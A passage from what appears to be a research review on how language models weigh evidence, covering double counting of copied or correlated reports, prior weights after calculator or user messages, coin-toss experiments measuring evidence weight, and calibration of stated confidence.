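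Two older open models, tested with a slightly different prompt, made larger errors. At full dependence, the correct answer is 0.65, but their estimated weights imply about 0.89 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.97 for Gemma 3 27B.

The near-perfect scores of Opus and Sol show that they can do the calculation when a prompt supplies every number, but real documents rarely supply them all. In a follow-up with 998 of the worlds, the prompt described dependence only in words. Both models had come within 0.001 of the original posterior in all 998 worlds when they had the numbers. Without them, Opus did so in 319 worlds and Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had the information needed for an exact answer. Both still gave agreeing reports relatively less weight when the dependence was higher.

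Writing out the calculation may matter too. In another follow-up, the models were told not to show their reasoning. Haiku's average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and it came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 75 of 998 worlds, down from 375.

Layout made little difference, as in the experiments with two observers. Grouping the reports under source headings reduced the average squared error by less than 0.002 at every level of dependence.

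### Telling models to count each source once

Developers often try to prevent double counting by keeping one document per source or by telling the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the model to use only the earliest report from each source. This is correct when the reports are copies, but if they are independent, it discards two thirds of the evidence and, in the example, lowers the answer from 0.865 to 0.65.

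Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 worlds where errors were independent, and their answers became much worse. The table shows the average squared distance from the exact posterior.

| Dependence | Opus and Sol, plain list | Opus and Sol, count once | Haiku, plain list | Haiku, count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | about 0 | 0.0230 | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
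| 0.6 | about 0 | 0.0123 | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 | about 0 | 0 | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

A squared distance of 0.044 corresponds to a typical error of 21 percentage points. The models followed the instruction, so the error came from the instruction itself. The instruction made Haiku more accurate at the two higher levels of dependence, where Haiku's own answers were further from the truth than the rule's. At full dependence, it removed nearly all of Haiku's error.

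Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 worlds with independent errors, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the same as the prior, but its squared error still fell from 0.079 to 0.065. The instruction seems to have made Luna use the reports slightly more, which helped because it had been using them too little. A developer who checked only whether the models followed the rule would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

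A better rule would take the majority of each source's reports and count that as one report. If errors are independent, the rule's expected squared error is 0.019, less than half that of using the earliest report. Shao and colleagues computed this figure but did not test the rule on models. The general note did almost no harm but helped little where double counting was worst, reducing Haiku's squared error at full dependence by only 0.003.

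Instructions about sources can also make models discount evidence that isn't copied. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with an exact posterior for independent sensors. It found that statements about where documents came from reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds, which is only about one to three percentage points when starting from even odds.

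### Copies among search results

In ordinary text, nobody tells the model how strongly two documents depend on each other. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave six open models documents about disputed questions and measured how the models divided their token probability between two opposite answers. Showing four copies of a document instead of one raised the probability share of the answer that document supported in all six models, by 9 to 52 percentage points depending on the model and question set. When three of the models wrote their own answers, copying shifted their choices by 16 to 21 points.

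The same text also had more influence when it looked like several documents. The researchers presented 160 words from one document either as one record or as four records of 40 words each. Splitting the text raised the share of the supported answer by 10 to 33 points. In seven of eight comparisons, this raised it more than extending a single record from the first 40 words to all 160.

Some of that effect came from the headers and labels that accompany each extra record. In a stricter comparison, both versions had six labelled slots and the same total length, and only the number of slots containing the text differed. The effect then ranged from 1 to 13 points and was statistically clear in 12 of 16 cases. So models respond to the number of records itself, but much less than the simpler comparison suggests.

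Software can easily detect copies, but rewritten versions of one source are harder to detect. Liu, Zhou and Wang wrote four texts in different genres from a single marketing brief for a fictional product. Spreading the texts over four records instead of one increased their influence by 18 points for Qwen3-8B, 10 for Qwen3-4B and 27 for Phi-4-mini, but reduced it by 4 for Mistral 7B. Order can have large effects that these averages don't show. In a similar test with four independent sources, Qwen3-8B was 41 points more favourable to separate records in one order and 50 points less favourable in the reverse order.

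Liu, Zhou and Wang cite *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), in which repeating a claim could reverse 13 open models' preference for the more credible source. They also cite Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026), who found that duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved the accuracy of answers, while more diverse documents improved it a lot. If copies raise confidence without raising accuracy, calibration gets worse.

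A second report from the same source may contain new details, however, so an increase in confidence isn't always double counting. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, a study of medical papers about the same clinical trial. Their main measure was whether the model marked the second paper as independent corroboration, rather than the model's 0-to-100 support score. Models could recognise that two papers came from one trial and still mark the second as independent. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between identifying the more reliable observer and following that observer.

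Systems that combine several models can also count one report more than once, because the models may all be reading the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents drew conclusions from a shared feed of posts. More than half of the final decisions accepted a rumour, both when the agents voted and when a judge with access to the original posts reviewed their conclusions. Voting corrects errors only if the voters don't all make the same ones. Agreement across samples has a similar weakness as a measure of confidence, since the samples all come from one model and share its mistakes.

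### How a new report combines with what a model already believes

A model's own belief can also share a source of error with the report it receives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models combine their own beliefs with reports. They first measured the token probabilities that a model gave to various answers to an arithmetic problem. They then showed it one of those answers, as a calculator result or a user's message, and measured the probabilities again. For 4 × 28 + 15, the calculator might report 137 when the right answer is 127.

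Let $q$ be the model's probabilities before the message and $p$ its probabilities afterwards. If the message proposes answer $v$, and $y$ is another answer, their law is

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

Here $w$ is the weight the model gives to its earlier belief, and $\phi$ is the push towards the proposed answer. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$. A more reliable source should increase $\phi$ but leave $w$ unchanged.

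A lower weight on the prior can change which answer is more probable. Suppose only two answers are possible, a model initially considers $v$ nine times less likely than $y$, and the message should multiply the odds of $v$ by four. Bayes' rule then gives $v$ a probability of 0.31. A prior weight of 0.4 reduces the initial odds against $v$ from 9:1 to 2.4:1, so the same message raises the probability of $v$ to 0.62.

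Across nine open models, the estimated prior weights ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-4B to 0.64 for Llama 3.3 70B. Every model had a lower weight for calculator results (0.00 to 0.44) than for user messages (0.30 to 0.85). For Gemma 4 E4B, the earlier belief had no weight after a calculator result. In 51 other combinations of model and subject, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69.

A prior weight below 1 could be reasonable if the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, because an answer that both are prone to give by mistake is weaker evidence than one the model would never have produced. But a calculator is less likely than a person to share the model's mistakes, so the prior weight should be closer to 1 for a calculator's results than for a person's answers. The models' prior weights were instead further from 1 for the calculator's results.

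Shared mistakes are especially hard for a model to detect. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when a message proposed it, compared with 6% for other wrong answers of similar kind and size. Under Bayes' rule, a plausible answer should be more persuasive than an implausible one, so some of this difference is justified. But Shao and colleagues note that models from different companies often make the same errors, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

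### Repeated messages

If two sources are independent, the changes they cause in the log odds should add up. Kawada and Kellis found that a second message added less than it would have on its own, by between 39% and 71% of the first message's effect. So if each message alone would move the log odds by 10, the two together would move them by about 13 to 16. Later messages also had more influence than earlier ones, although the order shouldn't matter under Bayes' rule.

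The models discounted exact copies much more heavily. The next table shows how far the log odds moved towards a wrong answer when the same calculator result appeared one, two, four or eight times.

| Model | Once | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.0 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.6 |
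| Gemma 4 31B | 14.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.2 | 46.2 | 43.5 | 43.0 |

Eight copies of a calculator result had at most 27% more effect than one, and in some models they had less effect than one. This seems to conflict with the large effect of copied documents on the models that Liu, Zhou and Wang tested. The first calculator result may have moved the log odds so far that copies had little left to change, but this can't fully explain the difference, because a different second message still had a clear effect. Models may also recognise a tool result repeated twice in a row more easily than a passage repeated among several search results. Both experiments used token probabilities, so neither shows whether copies raise stated confidence.

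### Adopting answers a model has judged wrong

A model's judgement that an answer is wrong should count against that answer. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. Checking a proposed solution is easier than finding one. When asked in separate requests to check proposed solutions, with room to work through the puzzle, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. When a message proposed those same solutions and the models had to solve the puzzles, they adopted 93 to 100% of the ones they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution, adopted them all.

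These results show which solutions the models adopted, but the models didn't state how confident they were. A model could adopt a proposed solution because it found nothing better and still consider it doubtful. The checks also took place in separate conversations, so a model may never have checked a bad solution in the conversation where it adopted it. On problems in physics and molecular biology, where similar results appeared, ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available for working through each problem.

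Gemma 4 31B adopted wrong answers less often on those problems when it worked for longer, with the rate falling from 45% in the third of cases with the least working to 21% in the third with the most. The subject mattered too. On genetics problems about family trees, the same model gave its own solution for 80% of the proposals it had rejected, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for only 1%.

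## Do models keep track of how much evidence stands behind an answer?

Miscounting reports affects how confident a model becomes, which is separate from how easily new evidence changes its answer. A single prediction can't show how easily it would change, since one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both make heads 50% likely on the next toss. Li and colleagues therefore gave models new tosses and measured how far their predictions moved.

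### Measuring weight with new tosses

Every prompt described a coin with an unknown but fixed chance of heads. The researchers then created a belief about the coin in one of five ways:

- A *record* listed the tosses in order as a string of H and T.
- A *summary* gave only the counts, such as 16 heads and 48 tails in 64 tosses.
- A *told rate* was a claim about the chance of heads, from a source with a stated accuracy of 95% or 55%.
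- An *instruction* told the model to assume a particular chance of heads.
- An *edit* changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads.

The order of the tosses doesn't matter for a coin like this, so a record and a summary of it are the same evidence and should produce the same belief.

After reading the model's prediction, Li and colleagues added new tosses, usually sixteen, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and read the prediction again. They did this for many records and summaries and fitted a line to the results:

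$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ the share in the new tosses. The slope $a$ measures how much of the old belief survives, and $S$ measures how strongly the new tosses count. For $m$ new tosses, the weight of the old belief in observations is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

An ideal observer shows why this works. If the old evidence has $n$ tosses, it contains $n\pi$ heads, and the new tosses contain $m\kappa$. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads is

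$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{1 + n\pi + m\kappa}{n + m + 2}$$

so $a = n/(n+m+2)$ and $S = m/(n+m+2)$. Dividing one by the other and multiplying by $m$ leaves $w = n$. With 64 old tosses and sixteen new ones, $a$ is 64/82, $S$ is 16/82 and the weight is 64.

Because the weight is a ratio, a model can keep all its answers too close to 50% and still get the right weight. If both slopes are half as large as they should be, $w$ is still 64. But this works only if the model shrinks the effects of old and new evidence by the same factor. A model that reads sixteen new tosses well but a string of 64 badly will get a low weight, even if it can give the correct count for the string.

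Errors in the weight given to old evidence can change a prediction substantially. Suppose 32 of the 64 old tosses and 12 of the 16 new ones were heads. The right prediction for the probability of heads is 0.55. An observer who treated the old evidence as 9 tosses would predict 0.65, and one who treated it as 151 would predict 0.52.

### What 64 tosses are worth

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The models answered without reasoning first. One question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and another for the probability, as a percentage, that the next toss would be heads. The correct number is the same for both. The table shows how much 64 tosses counted in the models' answers.

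| Model | Record, expected heads | Summary, expected heads | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no usable answer | no usable answer | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
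| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every entry should be 64 tosses. The models gave records the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and summaries the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models did no better, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six smaller ones. The first entry for Llama means little, because changing the record from 25% to 75% heads moved that estimate by only about one point.

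The researchers also compared records and summaries directly, without the formula. For six of the models, they picked out records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced answers to the next-toss question within two points of each other, then added the same new tosses to both. An ideal observer's prediction should be about 10 points higher when the new tosses are mostly heads than when they are mostly tails. In Qwen3-8B, the gap was 12 points after a record and 26 after a summary. In Qwen3.8-27B, it was 11 after a record and 4 after a summary. Qwen3-32B had a gap of about 10 points for both, but in the other five models, the gap for one form was 1.6 to 2.5 times the gap for the other.

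This matters for assistants that replace a long history with a summary to save space. The assistant's current answer can stay the same while its belief becomes much easier or much harder to change. Since the error can go in either direction, a developer can't fix it with a constant correction.

### Does the weight grow with the evidence?

Li and colleagues conclude that weight depends more on the form of the evidence and on the question than on the amount of evidence. The next table gives the weights for 8 and 64 tosses under the next-toss question. They come from a separate set of prompts, so the weights for 64 tosses differ somewhat from those above.

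| Model | Record of 8 | Record of 64 | Summary of 8 | Summary of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 17 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 32 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.3 | 20 | 7.6 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4 | 55 | 5.2 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 22 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.0 | 28 | 7.7 | 108 |

The amount of evidence clearly matters. All six models gave more weight to a longer record, and five gave more weight to a summary with a larger count. But the three smallest models responded weakly to the stated count, and an eightfold increase changed the weight of a summary by a factor of only 0.8 to 1.7. In Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3-235B, a fourfold increase multiplied the weight by 3.2 to 4.8, which is close to the right proportion. Larger models therefore seem to respond better to a stated amount, although their weights are no closer to the correct values.

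The layout of the new tosses had a surprisingly large effect. This test used token probability, the chance that the model would write H rather than T as the next outcome. After a record of 64 tosses, the slope $S$ on 16 new ones should be about 0.20. Llama 3.1 8B's slope was 0.36 when just a line break and a short heading separated the new tosses from the record, and 0.00 when the new tosses continued the record's line. Between the same two layouts, the slope fell from 0.71 to 0.08 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.76 to 0.18 in Qwen3.8-27B.

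### The same belief under two questions

The wording of the question had an even larger effect on how much weight models gave to a rate they were told. Qwen3-8B gave the rate as much weight as 288 tosses when asked about the expected number of heads, but only as much as 10 when asked about the next toss. In Qwen3-32B, the weight fell from 77 tosses to 5.5. Llama 3.1 8B didn't move away from the rate at all in response to new tosses when asked about the expected number of heads, but gave it as much weight as 54 tosses when asked about the next toss.

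How much weight a stated rate should get depends on how far one trusts the source. Suppose a source claims that a coin lands heads 25% of the time. The source is right with 95% probability, and if it is wrong, every chance of heads is equally likely. If four of the next sixteen tosses are heads, the probability that the source was right rises to 99%, but if twelve are heads, it falls to 1%. An ideal observer would therefore keep the stated rate while the tosses agreed with it and drop it once they contradicted it. Under the expected-heads question, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less reliable source from the start and dropped that source's claim when the tosses contradicted it. Whatever the right weight is, it shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent questions the model is asked next.

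Some of the difference may arise because models answer the expected-heads question by copying a number. After a summary and sixteen new tosses, 74% of Qwen3-235B's answers to that question repeated the proportion in the summary. The other answers combined the counts, followed the new tosses or gave some other value. The weight of 100 in the first table therefore averages answers that used the new evidence with answers that did not, and it may not describe any single answer well.

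Answers based on instructions were more stable, as they should be. New tosses didn't change them in any of the six smaller models under the expected-heads question, but did shift them somewhat in four of those models under the next-toss question.

### Writing out the counts first

Li and colleagues found that three Qwen models gave the evidence nearly the correct weight on the next-toss question when they reasoned before answering. When the models answered directly, a record of 64 tosses counted as 17 to 30 tosses and a summary as 16 to 107. When they reasoned first, both counted as 58 to 67.

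After new tosses, each model added the old and new counts and calculated a proportion from the total in 94 to 99% of its written reasoning. The answers then followed the written counts, even when those were wrong. For example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. Qwen3.8-27B's answer matched its own count in 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount should change the answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 similarly did much worse on Shao and colleagues' problems when it couldn't write out its calculation.

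So these models can give evidence its proper weight when the amount appears as a number in a calculation. The calculation takes many tokens, with a median of 1,926 to 11,149 for a record of 64 tosses, depending on the model. It also requires evidence that can be counted. When told a rate instead, the models had to invent a rule, and they chose different ones. Qwen3.8-27B most often used the new tosses alone, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. A contract or a page of search results is more like a told rate than a string of tosses.

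Three commercial models did better than the open ones. The table shows what 64 tosses were worth to them.

| Model | Record, expected heads | Summary, expected heads | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, and it reasoned on 98% of the prompts, so it may also have reached its result by writing out counts. Gemini's result is more striking because it came close to 64 in every column while reasoning on only 5% of the prompts. GPT-6 Sol gave records about the right weight and summaries too little.

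These models received the question in the user's message, but in the main experiment it came at the start of the model's own reply. That change alone can alter the weights, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the first table. But Qwen3-235B also answered in this format, and its next-toss weights were 16 for a record and 44 for a summary. So not all current models fail to weigh 64 tosses properly, although nobody outside the companies can see what computation produces the better answers.

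### Do models re-read the evidence each time?

Li and colleagues propose that the open models work out a new prediction from the earlier text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. The weight would then depend on what is easy to recover from that text and on what the question asks for.

They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by hiding part of the record. With all 64 tosses visible, the record was worth 14.4 observations on the measure based on token probability. When they hid the first 48 tosses from everything after the record, the record was worth 4.2. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones visible, so a running count stored at those last tosses should have survived. However, hiding the earlier tosses also removed most of the record's effect on the current prediction, so the test can't rule out that the model stores the weight of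 evidence separately.

Another experiment tried to transfer the weight of one record to another. The researchers copied the activations at the end of a 64-toss record into the end of an 8-toss record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was still worth about 2 observations, compared with 21 for the long record. Adding the average difference between long and short records to the activations didn't transfer the weight either. These results would be expected if no count of the tosses existed, but the count could also be somewhere the researchers didn't copy.

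They had more success in changing a prediction without changing the evidence. Using a technique called activation steering, they found the direction in which activations differ between records with 75% and 25% heads, and added it once near the end of a sixteen-toss record. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, this typically shifted the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would have. But after sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama and at most 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% for a real record. The shift survived a passage of the same length about a town library, so the new tosses had undone it, not the extra text. The steered shift faded more than a real one because no tosses in the text supported the new prediction.

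Qwen3.8-27B fits this account less well. It kept 34 to 61% of the artificial shift, compared with 29% for a real record. Three quarters of its layers pass a compressed state forward instead of attending to all the earlier text, which may let a belief persist without support. It was the only model of this kind whose activations the researchers edited, so they can't tell whether this design is the cause.

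Re-reading is also an incomplete explanation. It explains why the form of the text matters, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model given a summary of 64 tosses would use the proportion and neglect the 64. A person who re-read a record before every answer could still count all 64 tosses each time. Li and colleagues suggest that direct answers don't require the total. Before testing three of the larger models, they wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. Their predictions that the question and the form of the evidence would matter held in five of six cases. Their more detailed predictions about how they would matter held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate.

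These results all come from one coin task, and no model was asked how much evidence it had. A model might correctly report that it had seen 64 tosses and still weigh them as if there were only 20, much as Qwen3.8-27B could identify the more reliable observer and still ignore that observer's record. Li and colleagues do not answer whether a model can predict how much new evidence would change its answer.

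### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

Models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Several theories treat this as a form of Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea by having models continue a sequence of 50 coin tosses with tosses of their own. Invented tosses carry no information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction. For any number of tosses $k$ ahead,

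$$P(\text{toss } n+1 \text{ is heads} \mid \text{record}) = P(\text{toss } n+k \text{ is heads} \mid \text{record})$$

This is called the martingale property. Most of the models roughly satisfied it over 25 invented tosses, but violations were more frequent over 100. Most models failed a similar test with numbers drawn from a bell curve. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They also point out that small errors accumulate in long sequences. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss, 63% of its 100-toss sequences would contain at least one error.

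A model's invented tosses can also reveal the weight of its belief without any new evidence. Across an ideal observer's invented sequences, the long-run share of heads should have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points after one head in two tosses, and 8 points after twenty heads in forty. In several models that are now old, Falck and colleagues measured how quickly this spread shrank as the record of tosses grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's spread was also too narrow for short records. That resembles the pattern Griffin and Tversky found in people. GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the ideal.

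A more favourable verdict comes from Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that small open models start with a bias towards heads but then update on tosses much as Bayes' rule requires. To fit the models' predictions, though, they had to let old tosses fade. Before each new toss, the counts of heads and tails shrink by a factor $\gamma$, so the total count $T$ becomes $\gamma T + 1$. However many tosses the model sees, the total can't grow past

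$$T_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The best-fitting values of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, which limits the total weight to between 1.4 and 11 tosses. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to poor starting beliefs, but even a limit of 11 would mean losing most of the weight of a hundred tosses. Some forgetting was reasonable in their experiment, because the coin's rate of heads changed halfway through and the prompt didn't say the rate was fixed.

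They also found that models without instruction training mostly ignored a statement of the coin's bias, and gave heads a probability of around 60 to 80% whatever bias was stated. Li and colleagues' results suggest a reason. When Llama 3.1 8B was told a rate, its stated estimate followed that rate almost one for one (a slope of 0.99), but its token probability for the next outcome hardly moved (0.01). A record of 64 tosses had the opposite effect, with slopes of 0.02 for the estimate of expected heads and 0.74 for the token probability. A researcher who measured only the stated estimate could therefore conclude that the model ignored the record, and one who measured only the token probability could conclude that it ignored the statement.

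Fading isn't universal either. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 coin tosses one at a time and predicted the next toss after each. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' predictions often moved much too far towards 0% or 100%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a Bayesian formula to a different task. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in the manner of a particular personality, and the researchers measured the probability $p$ that the model would answer the next question in the same manner. With $N$ examples and activation steering of strength $s$, their formula is

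$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + g\,N^{1-\alpha} + h\,s$$

where $b$, $g$, $h$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. Steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds, like a change in the prior. Independent examples should add to the log odds in proportion to their number, which would mean $\alpha = 0$. A positive $\alpha$ means that each further example counts for less. If it were 0.5, for instance, 64 examples would have only eight times the effect of one. The formula predicted average behaviour in cases left out of the fitting very well, with a correlation of 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B.

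A good fit doesn't show that the discount is justified, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ to match the models. Some discount may be right if the examples resemble each other, as with correlated reports. But both this formula and Gupta and colleagues' fading counts make models look Bayesian by changing how much the evidence counts. They support the claim that predictions move in a sensible direction, though researchers still have to estimate the weight of the evidence separately for each model.

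### Ranges and confidence in a probability

A range is the most direct way to state how well one knows a probability. The central 95% range for a coin's chance of heads runs from about 0.09 to 0.91 after one head in two tosses, and from about 0.35 to 0.65 after twenty heads in forty. A model that kept track of its evidence would give a much narrower range after the forty tosses.

Most of the available studies of ranges use factual questions instead, and models' ranges are far too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models for 99% ranges on estimation problems, and the ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. They suggest that models act as if they had access to only the middle of their own distribution of possible answers. Widening the ranges by an amount learned from past errors raised coverage to 99%, but this corrects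 the ranges on average and doesn't make each one respond to the evidence behind its answer. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked for a best estimate with a 95% range and found that extra reasoning didn't always help, whereas in the coin task reasoning gave the models a count to work with.

Another option is to ask a model for several candidate probabilities and a weight for each, as Jhang did. A model could then indicate thin evidence by spreading the weights over very different candidates. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) discusses a related approach that represents uncertainty by a set of plausible distributions, like the imprecise probabilities that Peden uses to measure the weight of evidence.

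Models can also turn a person's description of a belief into an explicit weight, measured in observations. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model read descriptions of someone's beliefs about a coin and turned them into beta distributions, whose two parameters act like counts of heads and tails. It chose 1 and 1 for a description with no information, 5 and 5 for a person who was "quite confident", and 18 and 2 for one who was "very certain" that the coin mostly landed heads. The beliefs were thus worth 2, 10 and 20 observations. After eight heads in ten tosses, Bayes' rule gave a probability of heads of 0.65 for the confident person and 0.87 for the certain one. The model only had to choose the parameters, because an exact formula did the updating.

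It is harder to choose how much weight a model's beliefs should get when the model must judge its own knowledge. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) used models' beliefs as starting points for statistical estimates from small samples. With 20 data points, four ways of using these beliefs each reduced the error in the estimated coefficients, from 1.10 without the beliefs to between 0.79 and 0.99. But the uncertainty ranges contained the true coefficient only 33 to 64% of the time, compared with 89% without the beliefs. With 50 data points, the error without the beliefs fell to 0.61, while under one of the four methods, which pooled two sets of beliefs, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. This method gave the beliefs so much weight that the extra data barely changed the result.

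## What produces the reported number, and can training tie it to evidence?

A model generates a stated confidence the same way it generates any other text. The number could depend on the evidence for the answer, on the mere fact that the model gave that answer, or on how often "95%" followed similar questions in training. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the model's activations or the conversation it reads.

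### Components that raise the number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, for the parts that raise stated confidence. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took the model's logits from just before it wrote its rating and subtracted the average for several low numbers (0 to 30) from the average for several high ones (70 to 99).

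The researchers then replaced wrong answers with correct ones and kept the cases where this sharply lowered confidence. By comparing activations in the two versions, they traced the difference to a small part of each network. In Qwen, 3,000 of 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect, and cutting them removed 75 to 79% of the gap between high and low reported numbers. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

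A control experiment suggests why substituting a correct answer lowered confidence. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with "politician" (the correct answer), "political leader", "priest" or "board game". Across many questions, these four kinds of replacement lowered the gap by 8.5, 8.2, 7.7 and 8.7, so an absurd answer lowered confidence about as much as the correct one. The components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model itself answered.

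Zhao and colleagues conclude that this part of the network is insensitive to correctness, but they searched for it only in cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. When they repeated the search on cases where the correct answer raised confidence, none of the ten most important components were the same. Other parts of the network may therefore respond to correctness. The study doesn't show how the two groups of components combine in an ordinary confidence report.

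The researchers also used activation steering to weaken the ten most important components. The table gives the results for Qwen at the best steering strength for each set of questions. The last column is the Brier score Qwen would get if it always reported a confidence equal to its accuracy.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier, constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
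| PopQA | about 17% | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen | 20% | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.162 |
| MMLU | 63% | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

Steering greatly reduced calibration error, but the steered reports were barely better than a constant confidence value on the first two sets and worse than one on the third. Most of the gain therefore came from lowering the numbers overall. Platt scaling, which converts each reported number into a new one using a curve fitted to past results, reduced calibration error even more in all four comparisons. Neither method makes confidence depend on evidence that did not affect it before.

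### A model's own answer and another model's advice

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that six open models reported up to 26% more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A model's own answer is usually the one it assigns the highest probability, so some extra confidence in it could reflect the model's stored knowledge, but that wouldn't explain a gap between identical answers. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

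Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied this effect and the opposite effect of contrary advice. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then read advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and chose again. The researchers varied whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and whether Gemma could see its first answer. They measured token probability, rescaled to match accuracy on separate questions.

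When Gemma received no advice and could not see its first answer, its confidence in that answer stayed almost exactly at the right level. When it could see the answer, its confidence was 21 points too high, although it had learned nothing new about the city.

Contrary advice had the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to

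$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 1.71$$

which is a probability of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lost 2.58 times as much confidence as Bayes' rule required when the adviser disagreed. When the adviser agreed, it gained only 1.10 times as much as it should have.

Gemma did respond to the adviser's accuracy, but it deferred too much even to an adviser who was right 50% of the time, which provides no evidence on a two-option question. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer about half the time even if its initial confidence had been 77%. When the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma switched about half the time even at 92% initial confidence, whereas an ideal observer would switch only if its initial confidence was below 60%.

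Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as excessive sensitivity to criticism. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma had no information showing that the advice contradicted that answer. It may have given all advice too much weight, an error that is harder to see when the advice agrees because confidence can't exceed 100%. For example, if a model is 80% sure and treats a 70% accurate adviser as 95% accurate, its confidence will fall 3.7 times as far as it should after disagreement but rise only 1.8 times as far as it should after agreement. Giving all advice too much weight would fit Kawada and Kellis's finding that models give their earlier beliefs too little weight once a message proposes an answer.

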